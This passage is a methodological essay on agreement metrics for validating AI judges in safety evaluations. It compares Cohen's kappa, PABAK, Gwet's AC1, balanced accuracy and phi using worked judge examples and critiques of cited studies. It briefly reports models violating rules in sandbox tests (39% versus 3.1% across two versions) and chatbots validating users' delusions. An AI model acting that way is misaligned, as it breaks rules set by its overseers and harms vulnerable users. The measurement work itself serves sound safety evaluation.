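Accuracy rises down the table while kappa falls sharply, because Judge B wrongly flags 4% of harmless responses. Among 1,000 responses, it makes 20 false alarms and 400 correct flags when 500 are harmful, but about 40 false alarms and only 8 correct flags when 10 are harmful. To keep a kappa of 0.60 at 1% prevalence with the same sensitivity, the judge would have to wrongly flag under 0.9% of harmless responses.

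The formula also implies that kappa equals J, and so depends only on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, when exactly half the responses are harmful or when the judge flags exactly as many responses as are harmful. Otherwise, kappa also depends on the proportion of harmful responses in the sample.

This can happen between two versions of one model. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, the violation rate was 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A judge with Judge B's error rates would have a kappa of 0.78 on the older model's runs and 0.50 on the newer model's. A team that rechecked its judge for each release might conclude that the judge had gotten worse, when the only change was that the model misbehaved less often.

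The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as the mix of responses changes. As the example from Chouldechova and colleagues showed, they can differ between the systems under test, so a fall in kappa may reflect both a different mix of responses and a change in sensitivity or specificity. Readers can separate the two causes with the two-by-two table, but not with kappa alone.

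### The paradoxes of Feinstein and Cicchetti

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two odd results of this kind in a 1990 article on high agreement with low kappa. One is that raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa if one label dominates. Judge B's 95.2% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 when 5% of the responses are harmful. The same agreement would give a kappa of 0.90 if both raters split their labels evenly.

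The other paradox concerns raters who differ over how common a label is. At the same level of agreement and with the same dominant label, kappa is higher when the raters' label frequencies differ than when they match. Three judges that are each right on 95% of the 1,000 responses in the running example can illustrate it:

| How the judge's 50 errors divide | Flag rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50 missed harmful responses (Judge A) | 0% | 0 |
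| 25 missed, 25 false alarms | 5% | 0.47 |
| 50 false alarms | 10% | 0.64 |

The judge in the middle row flags exactly as many responses as the reference labels do, and yet it has a lower kappa than the one that flags twice as many. Between two doctors of equal standing this does look perverse. When one rater is the reference it makes more sense, because the judge in the last row finds every harmful response and the one in the middle row finds half. But the middle judge's labels give the correct violation rate of 5%, while the last judge's give 10%. So a higher kappa doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the violation rate, even on the same responses. (The effect also isn't symmetrical. Judge A's flag rate differs from the reference rate as well, but downwards, and its kappa is the lowest of the three.)

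### One label only, and very few positives

When both raters give every response the same label, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because it becomes 0 divided by 0. If only one rater gives every response the same label, kappa is exactly 0, however often the two agree. Norman and colleagues found this with RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better answer with a worse one. The usual software puts the better answer first every time, so the correct label is always "A" and kappa is 0 for every judge. Before testing the newest models, they had predicted that kappa would not exceed 0.05. Once they randomised the order of each pair, it ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

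Samples just short of this extreme give erratic values. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether a judge gives the same label to a response and to its translations. The responses were to 300 requests in areas such as financial advice and automated decisions, in English and five other languages. When labeling whether a response was a refusal, Command-A gave matching labels in 99.89% of comparisons but had an alpha of 0.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching labels in 99.88% and had an alpha of 0.86. GPT-4o-mini gave matching labels in every comparison, and its alpha was undefined.

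Each judge gave about 1,800 labels, 300 in each of six languages. A single stray "refusal" among them produces an overlap of 99.89% and an alpha of exactly 0, which matches Command-A's result. Gemini's figures would fit a judge that labelled one response a refusal in all six languages and also gave one stray label. If so, that one response accounts for the whole difference between an alpha of 0, which means agreement no better than chance, and Gemini's 0.86.

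Kappa is still uncertain in less extreme samples. The usual large-sample formula gives Judge B a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.70 from 1,000 labels, and the interval is this wide mainly because only 50 of the labeled responses were harmful. With 200 labels in the same proportions, and so 10 harmful responses, the interval would be about 0.37 to 0.83. The kappas that Gringras reported from 50 rescored responses per benchmark, such as 0.49 for the refusal items, are uncertain by more than 0.2 in either direction. Reducing this uncertainty by random sampling takes many labels when harm is rare, since at 1% prevalence a tester needs about 5,000 to obtain 50 harmful cases.

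### Whether the dependence on prevalence is a fault

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about how class imbalance affects kappa, because doctors also look for rare conditions. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* emphasised that kappa depends strongly on the true prevalence. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, noted that several authors wanted researchers to assess prevalence before comparing reliability studies.

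Critics object that kappa depends on the sample as well as the judge. Judge B recognises 80% of harmful responses and passes 96% of harmless ones in every sample, yet its kappa can be 0.76 or 0.04. On this view, kappa unfairly gives a good judge a low score when one class is rare. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the combination of high agreement and low kappa "highly contradictory". *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* argues that clinicians want to know how likely a colleague is to reach the same diagnosis. Kappa doesn't give that probability, because it measures agreement relative to chance. The paper recommends reporting specific agreement, which is calculated separately for each label. On a sample of 50 harmful and 950 harmless responses, Judge B's specific agreement is 2 × 40 / (50 + 78) = 62.5% on "harmful" and 2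 × 912 / (950 + 922) = 97.4% on "harmless".

Vach and Gerke argue that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, and that any reasonable measure has to account for both the agreement rate and the prevalence. An agreement of 80% may be respectable if each rater labels about half the items positive. If each labels 90% positive, it is the lowest agreement possible, since they can disagree on at most 20% of the items. Kappa is then −0.11, while Gwet's AC1, a rival coefficient designed to avoid kappa's paradoxes, is 0.76. Kappa's defenders argue that a low kappa reflects how much harder it is to tell items apart when nearly all of them are alike.

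Critics of kappa want a measure of the judge that they can carry from one sample to another, while defenders want to know how well the labels separate the cases in a particular sample. Both matter to a safety tester. When harm falls to 1%, Judge B is no worse at recognising it, but five out of six of its flags are false alarms, and the violation rate calculated from its labels is 4.8% instead of 1%. A kappa of 0.27 is a fair warning about those labels, but it would be a poor reason to replace Judge B with a judge that had a kappa of 0.60 on a more evenly divided sample.

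The dispute matters less if testers publish the counts. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (online 2018) advises researchers always to report kappa with the original results. From the four cells of the table, a reader can calculate kappa, sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and choose among them. Other metrics have the same problem. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, warns computational linguists that error rates, precision and the F-measure can't support comparisons between algorithms unless researchers control for skewed labels.

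### Verbal bands

Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually on a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

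The meaning of these words depends on prevalence. Judge B's agreement is "substantial" when half the responses are harmful, "moderate" at 5%, "fair" at 1% and "slight" at 0.1%. Whether a judge meets a requirement such as "use only judges with substantial agreement" therefore depends on how the testers assembled the validation set. They could meet it by adding harmful examples until the labels were more balanced, without improving the judge. Adding such examples is often sensible because it gives a better estimate of sensitivity, but the resulting kappa describes the enriched set and is a poor guide to the labels on ordinary traffic.

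Small samples make the verbal labels even less reliable. The interval for Judge B on 200 responses, from 0.37 to 0.83, spans four of the bands. Values near a boundary are also easy to round up into the higher band. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between its two human raters and describes it as "substantial" in one place and "almost perfect" in another.

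The same problem affects reviews of many studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies in which language models judged medical outputs, and concludes that the judges often show moderate to strong alignment with experts, though reliability varies a lot between tasks. The studies measure alignment with agreement rates, kappas and correlations on tasks with different mixes of labels, so a judge with "moderate" alignment in one study may be better than a judge with "strong" alignment in another.

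### The 21-judge study

Norman and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison of raw agreement and kappa for language-model judges. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks from 21 judges, which came from nine providers and included models released as late as March 2026. On the best-known benchmark, MT-Bench, people compare two chatbots' answers to the same question and either pick a winner or call a tie. Every judge's raw agreement with the human verdicts on MT-Bench was at least 0.338 higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

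The paper concludes that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate, which is true in general. Its explanation for the size of the gap is less convincing. Norman and colleagues attribute it to MT-Bench's balanced labels, which they believe raise chance agreement to about one third. Balance actually has the opposite effect. When two raters use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is at its lowest if the labels are evenly split, 0.5 for two labels and 0.33 for three. Rearranging the definition of kappa gives the chance agreement that any pair of published figures implies:

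p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

Gemini's kappa is (0.849 − 0.511) / 0.489, or 0.69, which is about 16 points below its match rate of 0.849. If chance agreement were one third, the same match rate would give a kappa of 0.77, and the gap would be under 8 points.

Ties are the more likely cause. The study's match rate leaves out items that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them. The original MT-Bench results support this explanation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85% of first-turn comparisons when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, close to the values that Norman and colleagues report. If the kappa does include ties, about half of Gemini's 34-point gap comes from including them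 and the other half from correcting for chance.

The same mismatch probably affects the figures for human raters. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports a raw agreement of 0.827 and an alpha of 0.478 between people on MT-Bench, and attributes the difference to chance. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.67, while the implied values for the four language models compared with people lie between 0.42 and 0.51. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed 81% to 82% of the time without ties and 63% to 67% with them, so the 0.827 looks like a figure without ties. If so, GPT-4's raw agreement of 0.671 isn't comparable with it, and the alphas (0.396 for GPT-4 and 0.478 for people) better show how far GPT-4 fell short.

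RewardBench is a check on the formula, because randomising the order of the answers balances its two labels. Chance agreement should then be about 0.5 and kappa about twice the match rate minus one. Claude Opus 4.6's match rate of 0.943 gives a predicted kappa of 0.886, and the reported value was 0.879. The average gap between match rate and kappa was only about 10 points. Norman and colleagues describe RewardBench's labels as imbalanced and say the smaller gap is what Cohen's correction predicts, but their own randomisation had balanced the labels.

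Comparisons between judges on a single benchmark are still valid, because every judge is scored against the same human labels. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges' kappas range from 0.376 to 0.511. On JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct answers, they range from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench tests judgements of preference, on which people often differ, and this probably limits how high any judge can score. A tester who needs a judge to recognise correct instructions for a dangerous procedure would learn more from a benchmark like JudgeBench.

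The study also tested whether judges agree with themselves. Norman and colleagues repeated each judgment three to five times and calculated alpha across the runs. Reliability figures like this can't detect a bias that recurs on every run, even when they correct for chance. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha in the study, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias. When the researchers presented every pair in both orders, its share of wins for the first answer was 19 points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points.

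They recommend that testers report kappa or alpha beside any match rate, swap the order of answers, repeat the judgments at least three times and use at least two kinds of benchmark. This procedure would be more useful if it also included reporting the label frequencies and the set of items behind each number, because readers could then have traced the 34-point gap to its causes.

### Kappa in two safety studies

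Reese and colleagues used kappa to check three LLM judges that assessed how chatbots respond to people who show signs of psychosis. They wrote 16 test messages from published clinical cases and collected answers from four models. Two people labelled each of the 64 answers on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it validated the user's delusion, and settled their differences by discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 against these agreed labels, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three had 0.74.

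They chose kappa over the F1 score because it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". F1 is the specific agreement on the positive label, so it ignores correct negatives. The claim is right in that a judge that always gives the more common label has a kappa of 0, whereas its F1 can be very high if that label is the positive one. But kappa still changes with the class balance. As the share of harmful responses drops from 50% to 1%, Judge B's F1 drops from 0.87 to 0.28 and its kappa from 0.76 to 0.27. When positives are rare, the two measures are nearly equal.

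This affects how to read the results for each criterion. Gemini agreed perfectly with people on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, while the vote of three models reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a response embellished the delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define, which is plausible. But a criterion can also have a low kappa because few responses meet it, and a sample of 64 responses leaves a wide margin of error. They ran each judge 25 times, which averages out the variation between runs but adds no new responses.

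Pooling the criteria can also inflate kappa. Suppose nearly every answer met one criterion and almost none met another. A judge that had learned only which criterion was usually met would have a high kappa over the pooled labels but a kappa near 0 on each criterion separately. Differences between the criteria may therefore explain part of the overall figure of 0.75. The difference of 0.01 between the best judge and the vote of three is too small to favour either.

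Vishnubhotla and colleagues printed the raw percentage beside every alpha, on the grounds that chance-corrected measures are hard to interpret when one label dominates. Besides the translation test, they measured how far their six judges agreed with one another. These are the results for English responses on two of the criteria:

| Criterion and type of request | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
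| Refusal, violent or criminal requests | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Refusal, advice and decisions | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Safety, violent or criminal requests | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Safety, advice and decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |

Reporting raw agreement alongside alpha helps to separate two kinds of low alpha. Almost none of the advice responses were refusals, so the sample could hardly test whether the judges recognise one. The same judges agreed very well on refusals to violent or criminal requests, which were common. The low alpha for refusals in the advice responses therefore probably reflects the sample. In Telugu it dropped to 0.05 although raw agreement was still 99.2%. For safety, raw agreement is low as well, and the alpha reflects a real disagreement about what "safe" means. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice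 at all, while the other judges mostly called them safe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also interpret some cases of high overlap and low alpha as evidence that the judges are unreliable. The data don't support this conclusion when only a handful of responses have the rarer label. A third column with the number of responses given that label would show readers when an alpha depends on one or two of them.

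## Balanced accuracy, Gwet's AC1 and other replacements for kappa

Testers who distrust kappa because it falls when one label dominates have two main alternatives. They can still measure agreement beyond chance but estimate chance differently, as PABAK and Gwet's AC1 do. Or they can treat the reference labels as the truth and measure how often the judge is right on each class, as Youden's J and balanced accuracy do. The Matthews coefficient, a correlation between the judge's labels and the reference labels, shares features with both. In the running example, Judge A never flags anything, while Judge B finds 40 of the 50 harmful responses and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 harmless ones.

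| Metric | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.60 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.904 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.947 | 0.945 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Matthews coefficient | undefined | 0.62 |

PABAK barely separates the two judges, and AC1 ranks the one that does nothing slightly higher.

### How PABAK and AC1 define chance

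Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 1/k for k labels, as the correction for guessing does, so with two labels it equals 2p_o − 1. "Bias" here means the difference between the two raters' flag rates, and Byrt, Bishop and Carlin defined an index for it in 1993, according to *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*. PABAK is the kappa of an imaginary table in which the agreements split evenly between the two labels and the errors split evenly between misses and false alarms. For Judge A, that table has 475 agreements on "harmful", 475 on "harmless", 25 misses and 25 false alarms. A judge with those counts would find 95% of harmful responses, but Judge A finds none.

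AC1 has a more elaborate model behind it. In Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, the statistician Kilem Gwet looked for the origin of kappa's paradoxes and offered AC1 as a more stable coefficient. Vach and Gerke set out the steps. Each rater is certain about some items and flips a fair coin on the others. When at least one of the raters flips a coin, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which this happens. Nobody can observe that share. Gwet estimates it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two flag rates, on the grounds that evenly split labels may hint at random labelling. This gives

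AC1 = (p_o − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, the chance term can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

For Judge B, π is 6.4%, so the formula treats 24% of the responses as coin flips and puts chance agreement at 12%. For Judge A, π is 2.5%, so it treats 10% as coin flips and puts chance agreement at 5%. Judge A scores higher because it flags so few responses that the formula assumes less guessing.

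### The case for AC1

Kappa can be hard to use when all or nearly all the labels are the same. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for labels that two models gave to research papers. In one group all the papers were about race by design, so kappa was undefined and the comparison relied on the other two measures. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) examines where language models and people disagree about whether a document is relevant to a search query. Only 27% of the query-document pairs in one dataset and 15% in the other were relevant. Mohtadi and Demartini sorted the pairs into clusters of similar meaning, and in clusters where nearly all the labels were the same, kappa fell towards zero while AC1 still varied.

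Konstantinidis, Le and Gao also make a statistical argument for AC1. In their simulations, cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and they recommend it when samples are small and one label dominates. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement metrics, describes AC1 in similar terms and mentions recent studies that report it alongside kappa.

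Vach and Gerke counted 3 references to Gwet's AC1 article in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They suggest that one cause of the increase was *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which compared the two coefficients using clinicians' interviews of 67 patients for personality disorders. Gwet was one of its four authors.

### The case against

A stable metric is useful only if it measures something the tester wants to know. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets in which one of its two annotators chose the dominant label every time. AC1 and raw agreement were high, and the paper concludes that reliability was strong. That annotator's labels are exactly like Judge A's. The annotator may well have been right, since most of the items were probably correct, and high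 raw agreement is fair evidence of that. But the labels can't show whether the annotator would have recognised an incorrect item, and a kappa of 0 is a reasonable warning about this.

AC1 isn't independent of prevalence either. This table sets AC1 and the Matthews coefficient beside Judge B's kappas from the previous section, with the same fixed error rates:

| Harmful responses | Kappa, Judge B | Matthews, Judge B | AC1, Judge B | AC1, Judge A |
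|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.762 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.895 | 0.756 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.956 | 0.990 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.958 | 0.999 |

Vach and Gerke explain why kappa falls and AC1 rises as harm becomes rarer. If two raters label independently and each flags a share π of the items, they are expected to disagree on 2π(1 − π) of them. Kappa compares observed agreement with expected agreement, which grows as one label comes to dominate, while AC1 compares it with expected disagreement, which shrinks. Two raters who each flag 5% of responses independently and at random agree 90.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.895.

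This also affects comparisons within a study. Mohtadi and Demartini treat a large difference in AC1 between clusters as a sign that a model's judgments are prone to bias. A judge with Judge B's error rates would have an AC1 of 0.76 in a balanced cluster and 0.95 in one where 5% of the documents are relevant, so some of the variation they found may come from differences in the share of relevant documents.

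Vach and Gerke accept that AC1 might have a role of its own, but they object to presenting it as a repaired kappa, to combining the two in one meta-analysis, and to describing AC1 values with the bands that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, as Wongpakaran and colleagues did. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, which criticises kappa, agrees with their objection to using the bands. *Multi-Label Agreement* points out that every chance term follows from a model of how raters would label without the agreement of interest, so a new chance term changes the quantity being estimated.

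### A pass mark that a silent judge can meet

The danger is greatest when testers require a minimum value for one of these coefficients. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, built a simulated witness for lawyers to practise questioning, and used a language model to judge its behaviour. They checked the judge against their own labels and took a PABAK of at least 0.70 as evidence of strong agreement. With two labels, that means matching at least 85% of their labels. A judge that never flags anything matches all the negatives, so it passes whenever prevalence is 15% or less. The same judge would reach an AC1 of 0.70 at any prevalence up to about 24%.

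Something close to this happened in their first test, which asked a cooperative witness to accept personal blame. The witness passed if it stayed cooperative without fully accepting the blame. The human annotators marked six of 48 answers as failures, but the judge passed all 48. Kappa is therefore 0, but PABAK is 0.75 and AC1 is 0.858, and the paper describes the agreement as strong. The judge failed 1% of the full set of 300 answers, while the annotators failed 12.5% of their sample.

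The disagreement doesn't prove the judge wrong. Vetticaden and colleagues reread the six answers and concluded that the judge had applied the written rule correctly. If they are right, the sample contained no failures and couldn't show whether the judge would catch one. If the original labels were right, the judge missed every failure, yet PABAK is 0.75 in both cases.

They also kept two measures with a PABAK between 0.60 and 0.69 because a second coefficient, AC1, corroborated them. But AC1's chance term is never larger than 1/k, the chance term in PABAK, so AC1 can't be lower than PABAK on the same labels.

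### Balanced accuracy and the slope of a judge

Most safety tests need a violation rate, often to compare two models, rather than agreement between raters for its own sake. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, argue that testers should choose their judge for that purpose. They want a metric that stays the same when the class mix changes, doesn't depend on which class is called positive, and reflects the judge's performance on both classes. Accuracy, precision and F1 each fail at least one of these conditions, and kappa fails the first. The paper also argues that consistency between raters is the wrong target when the true labels are known.

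Youden's J, which is sensitivity (Se) plus specificity (Sp) minus one, meets all three conditions, and it follows directly from the way a judge distorts a violation rate. If the true rate is x, the judge's flag rate, and so the measured rate, is

y = x·Se + (1 − x)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + J·x

This is a straight line with slope J. If two models have true rates x₁ and x₂, the term 1 − Sp cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other:

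y₁ − y₂ = J·(x₁ − x₂)

The judge therefore multiplies every true difference between models by J. For Judge B, the measured rate is y = 0.04 + 0.76x, where x is the true rate. Two models with true rates of 5% and 3% get measured rates of 7.8% and 6.3%, so a gap of 2 points becomes 1.5. Judge A's slope is 0, so every model looks equally safe. A judge with a negative J would rank the models in reverse.

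Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2, where J is Youden's J, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues recommend it because people are used to a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that guesses gets 0.5.

J corrects for chance, although Collot and colleagues call such a correction irrelevant when the truth is known. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, illustrate this with three students who look up 25%, 50% and 75% of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. Their J scores are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, regardless of what share of the correct answers are "yes" or how often the students write "yes".

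### One correlation under five names

The Matthews coefficient, also called phi, is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that on two-label data it equals Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks, and ranking data with only two values just shifts and rescales it, which leaves the correlation unchanged. For Kendall's, the judge orders TP × TN pairs of responses correctly and FN × FP pairs wrongly, and the formula reduces to phi. Reporting several of these coefficients on two-label data therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

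Kappa is a different number, but a close relative. With q for the judge's flag rate and c short for x(1 − x)J,

phi = c / √[x(1 − q) · q(1 − x)] and kappa = c / ½[x(1 − q) + q(1 − x)]

The denominators of phi and kappa average the same two quantities, phi's with a geometric mean and kappa's with an arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is never smaller, so kappa is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal only when the judge flags as many responses as the reference labels do. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend using the gap between phi and kappa to measure how much the two flag rates differ. For Judge B, phi is 0.62 and kappa is 0.60, a gap that is harder to interpret than the flag rates themselves, 7.8% and 5%.

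Phi also connects J to the number of responses a tester needs. Chicco and colleagues derive the relation

phi = J × √[x(1 − x) / (q(1 − q))]

A rate q measured on n responses has a sampling variance of q(1 − q)/n, and the judge's errors multiply the true difference between two models by J. To detect a small difference as reliably as with a perfect judge, the tester needs 1/phi² times as many responses. Judge B has a J of 0.76 at any rate of harmful responses, but the tester needs 2.6 times as many responses when about 5% are harmful and 8 times as many when 1% are.

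In an extreme example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier has 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and one case in a thousand is positive. J is 0.94, phi is 0.136, and only about 2% of the flags are correct. Despite the title of their paper, they advise using J to compare classifiers tested on different datasets, because phi changes with prevalence. They prefer phi when a single number has to guarantee that sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of both kinds of label are all high.

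### Testing the argument for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues illustrate their argument with two judges that checked 1,000 responses for safety violations. Judge C caught 63 of the 83 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge D caught 47 and raised 69. (The paper calls them A and B.) The last column adds a judge that never flags anything.

| Metric | Judge C | Judge D | Never flags |
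|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Phi | 0.43 | 0.42 | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Judge D scores higher than Judge C on accuracy, F1 and kappa, but lower on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call Judge C the correct choice because its slope is 0.61 and Judge D's is 0.49. The judge that never flags anything scores higher than both on accuracy and AC1, which is a good reason not to choose a judge by either metric.

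The case for Judge C over Judge D is weaker. Judge C's steeper slope gives a larger measured difference between models, but its false alarms add noise. At this prevalence the two effects nearly cancel, and testers would need 5.5 times as many responses with Judge C as with a perfect judge, and 5.6 times as many with Judge D. Below a prevalence of about 7%, they would need fewer with Judge D. In the paper's second example, one judge catches 25% of violations and passes 97.5% of the other responses, while a second judge catches 20% and passes all the others. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy, but at that example's 20% prevalence, testers would need about a third more responses with it to detect the same small difference between models. J measures how much of a true difference remains in the judge's results, but testers with limited samples also need to know how many responses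 it takes to detect that difference.

Their strongest evidence is a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with five models whose true violation rates ranged from 1% to 50% and three judges with randomly drawn error rates. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. When balanced accuracy picked the wrong judge, the loss in ranking quality was smaller than with the other metrics. Accuracy's loss more than doubled as violations became rare in the labelled set. The exact set-up is unclear because the main text describes 200 responses per model and 800 reference labels, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each.

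The simulation drew every sensitivity and false alarm rate uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real candidates are seldom that bad, and much of balanced accuracy's advantage may come from avoiding judges that nobody would consider. The simulation supports balanced accuracy over accuracy and F1 fairly well, but it left out kappa and phi, which are negative whenever J is and so would also identify the judges that are worse than guessing.

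All of this assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every model, which Collot and colleagues list as a limitation. The assumption fails in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, where the judge has 80% balanced accuracy on two equally harmful systems but makes one look 14 points more harmful than the other.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Computing J means treating one rater's labels as the truth. If Judge B's labels replaced the person's as the reference in the running example, balanced accuracy would fall from 0.88 to 0.75, while kappa, phi, PABAK and AC1 would stay the same. That asymmetry is appropriate if the reference labels are correct, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that their correctness is doubtful for the subjective, open-ended tasks on which testers use language-model judges most.

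Suppose 5% of responses are truly harmful, and the human labeller misses a tenth of them and mislabels 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 responses, the labeller marks 64 as harmful, 19 of them wrongly. A perfect judge agrees on only 45 of the 64, so its measured sensitivity is 70% and its balanced accuracy is 0.85, lower than Judge B's score against correct labels. If 1% of responses are harmful, the perfect judge's score drops to 0.66. Balanced accuracy is therefore independent of prevalence only when the reference labels are right, and small labelling errors distort the score most when harm is rare.

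Testers can check this by having two people label the same responses independently. Neither person's labels can be treated as the truth yet, so a chance-corrected coefficient such as kappa or alpha, reported with the counts, suits the comparison better than J. Once the two people have settled their disagreements, J or balanced accuracy is sensible for assessing the judge against the agreed labels.

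### When misses and false alarms differ in cost

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, so an error in the smaller class counts for more. With 83 violations and 917 harmless responses, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as about 11 false alarms, whereas accuracy counts the two errors equally. Judge D makes 16 more misses than Judge C and 64 fewer false alarms, so it is the better choice unless a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Judge D has higher accuracy and Judge C has higher balanced accuracy, but neither metric's weighting is based on what the tester knows about how bad each error is.

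The right ratio depends on what happens to a flagged response. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) studies models that decide which papers to include in a literature review. Reviewers usually catch an irrelevant paper when they read the full text, but a relevant paper that the model excludes is lost. The study uses AC1 for agreement, but it also reports the number of wrongly excluded papers, because two models with similar F1 scores can differ a lot on it. The same applies to a safety judge whose flags go to human reviewers, so its designers should accept many false alarms to avoid a miss. If the flags instead go straight into a published violation rate and harm is rare, false alarms cause most of the error.

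A tester can put this in a formula by choosing a cost for each miss, c_m, and each false alarm, c_f, and calculating the expected cost per response:

cost = c_m · x(1 − Se) + c_f · (1 − x)(1 − Sp)

Here x should be the prevalence expected in use, which may differ from the prevalence in the labelled set. Collot and colleagues note that some safety teams will want very high sensitivity, and advise them to check the error rate for each class as well.

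### When the judge cannot decide

A judge may also have the option to answer "cannot assess", and people who write reference labels sometimes do the same. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 recent papers on language-model judges and found that almost none presented their handling of such answers as a deliberate choice. They work through 100 items that a person and a judge each label as meeting a criterion, not meeting it, or impossible to assess:

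| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item if either rater abstains | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 |

Dropping the items shows how good the judge is on cases where both raters give a verdict, and the result describes the whole set only if the abstentions are unrelated to difficulty. Counting them as "not met" shows how well a system would work if it treated every undecided case as a no. The third method also gives credit for recognising cases that can't be assessed, but the tester has to decide whether confusing "met" with "cannot assess" is as bad as confusing "met" with "not met".

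If the criterion in a safety test is that a response is harmful, the second method has the drawback of counting every undecided response as harmless. The judge in the example labels 45 items as met and 35 as not met, and abstains on 20. Its measured violation rate is 45% if abstentions count as harmless, 56% if the tester drops them and 65% if they count as harmful. Counting them as harmful also lowers kappa to 0.34. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting the abstention rate as a separate result, since a kappa of 0.7 means something different when the judge skipped 40% of the items than when it skipped 5%.

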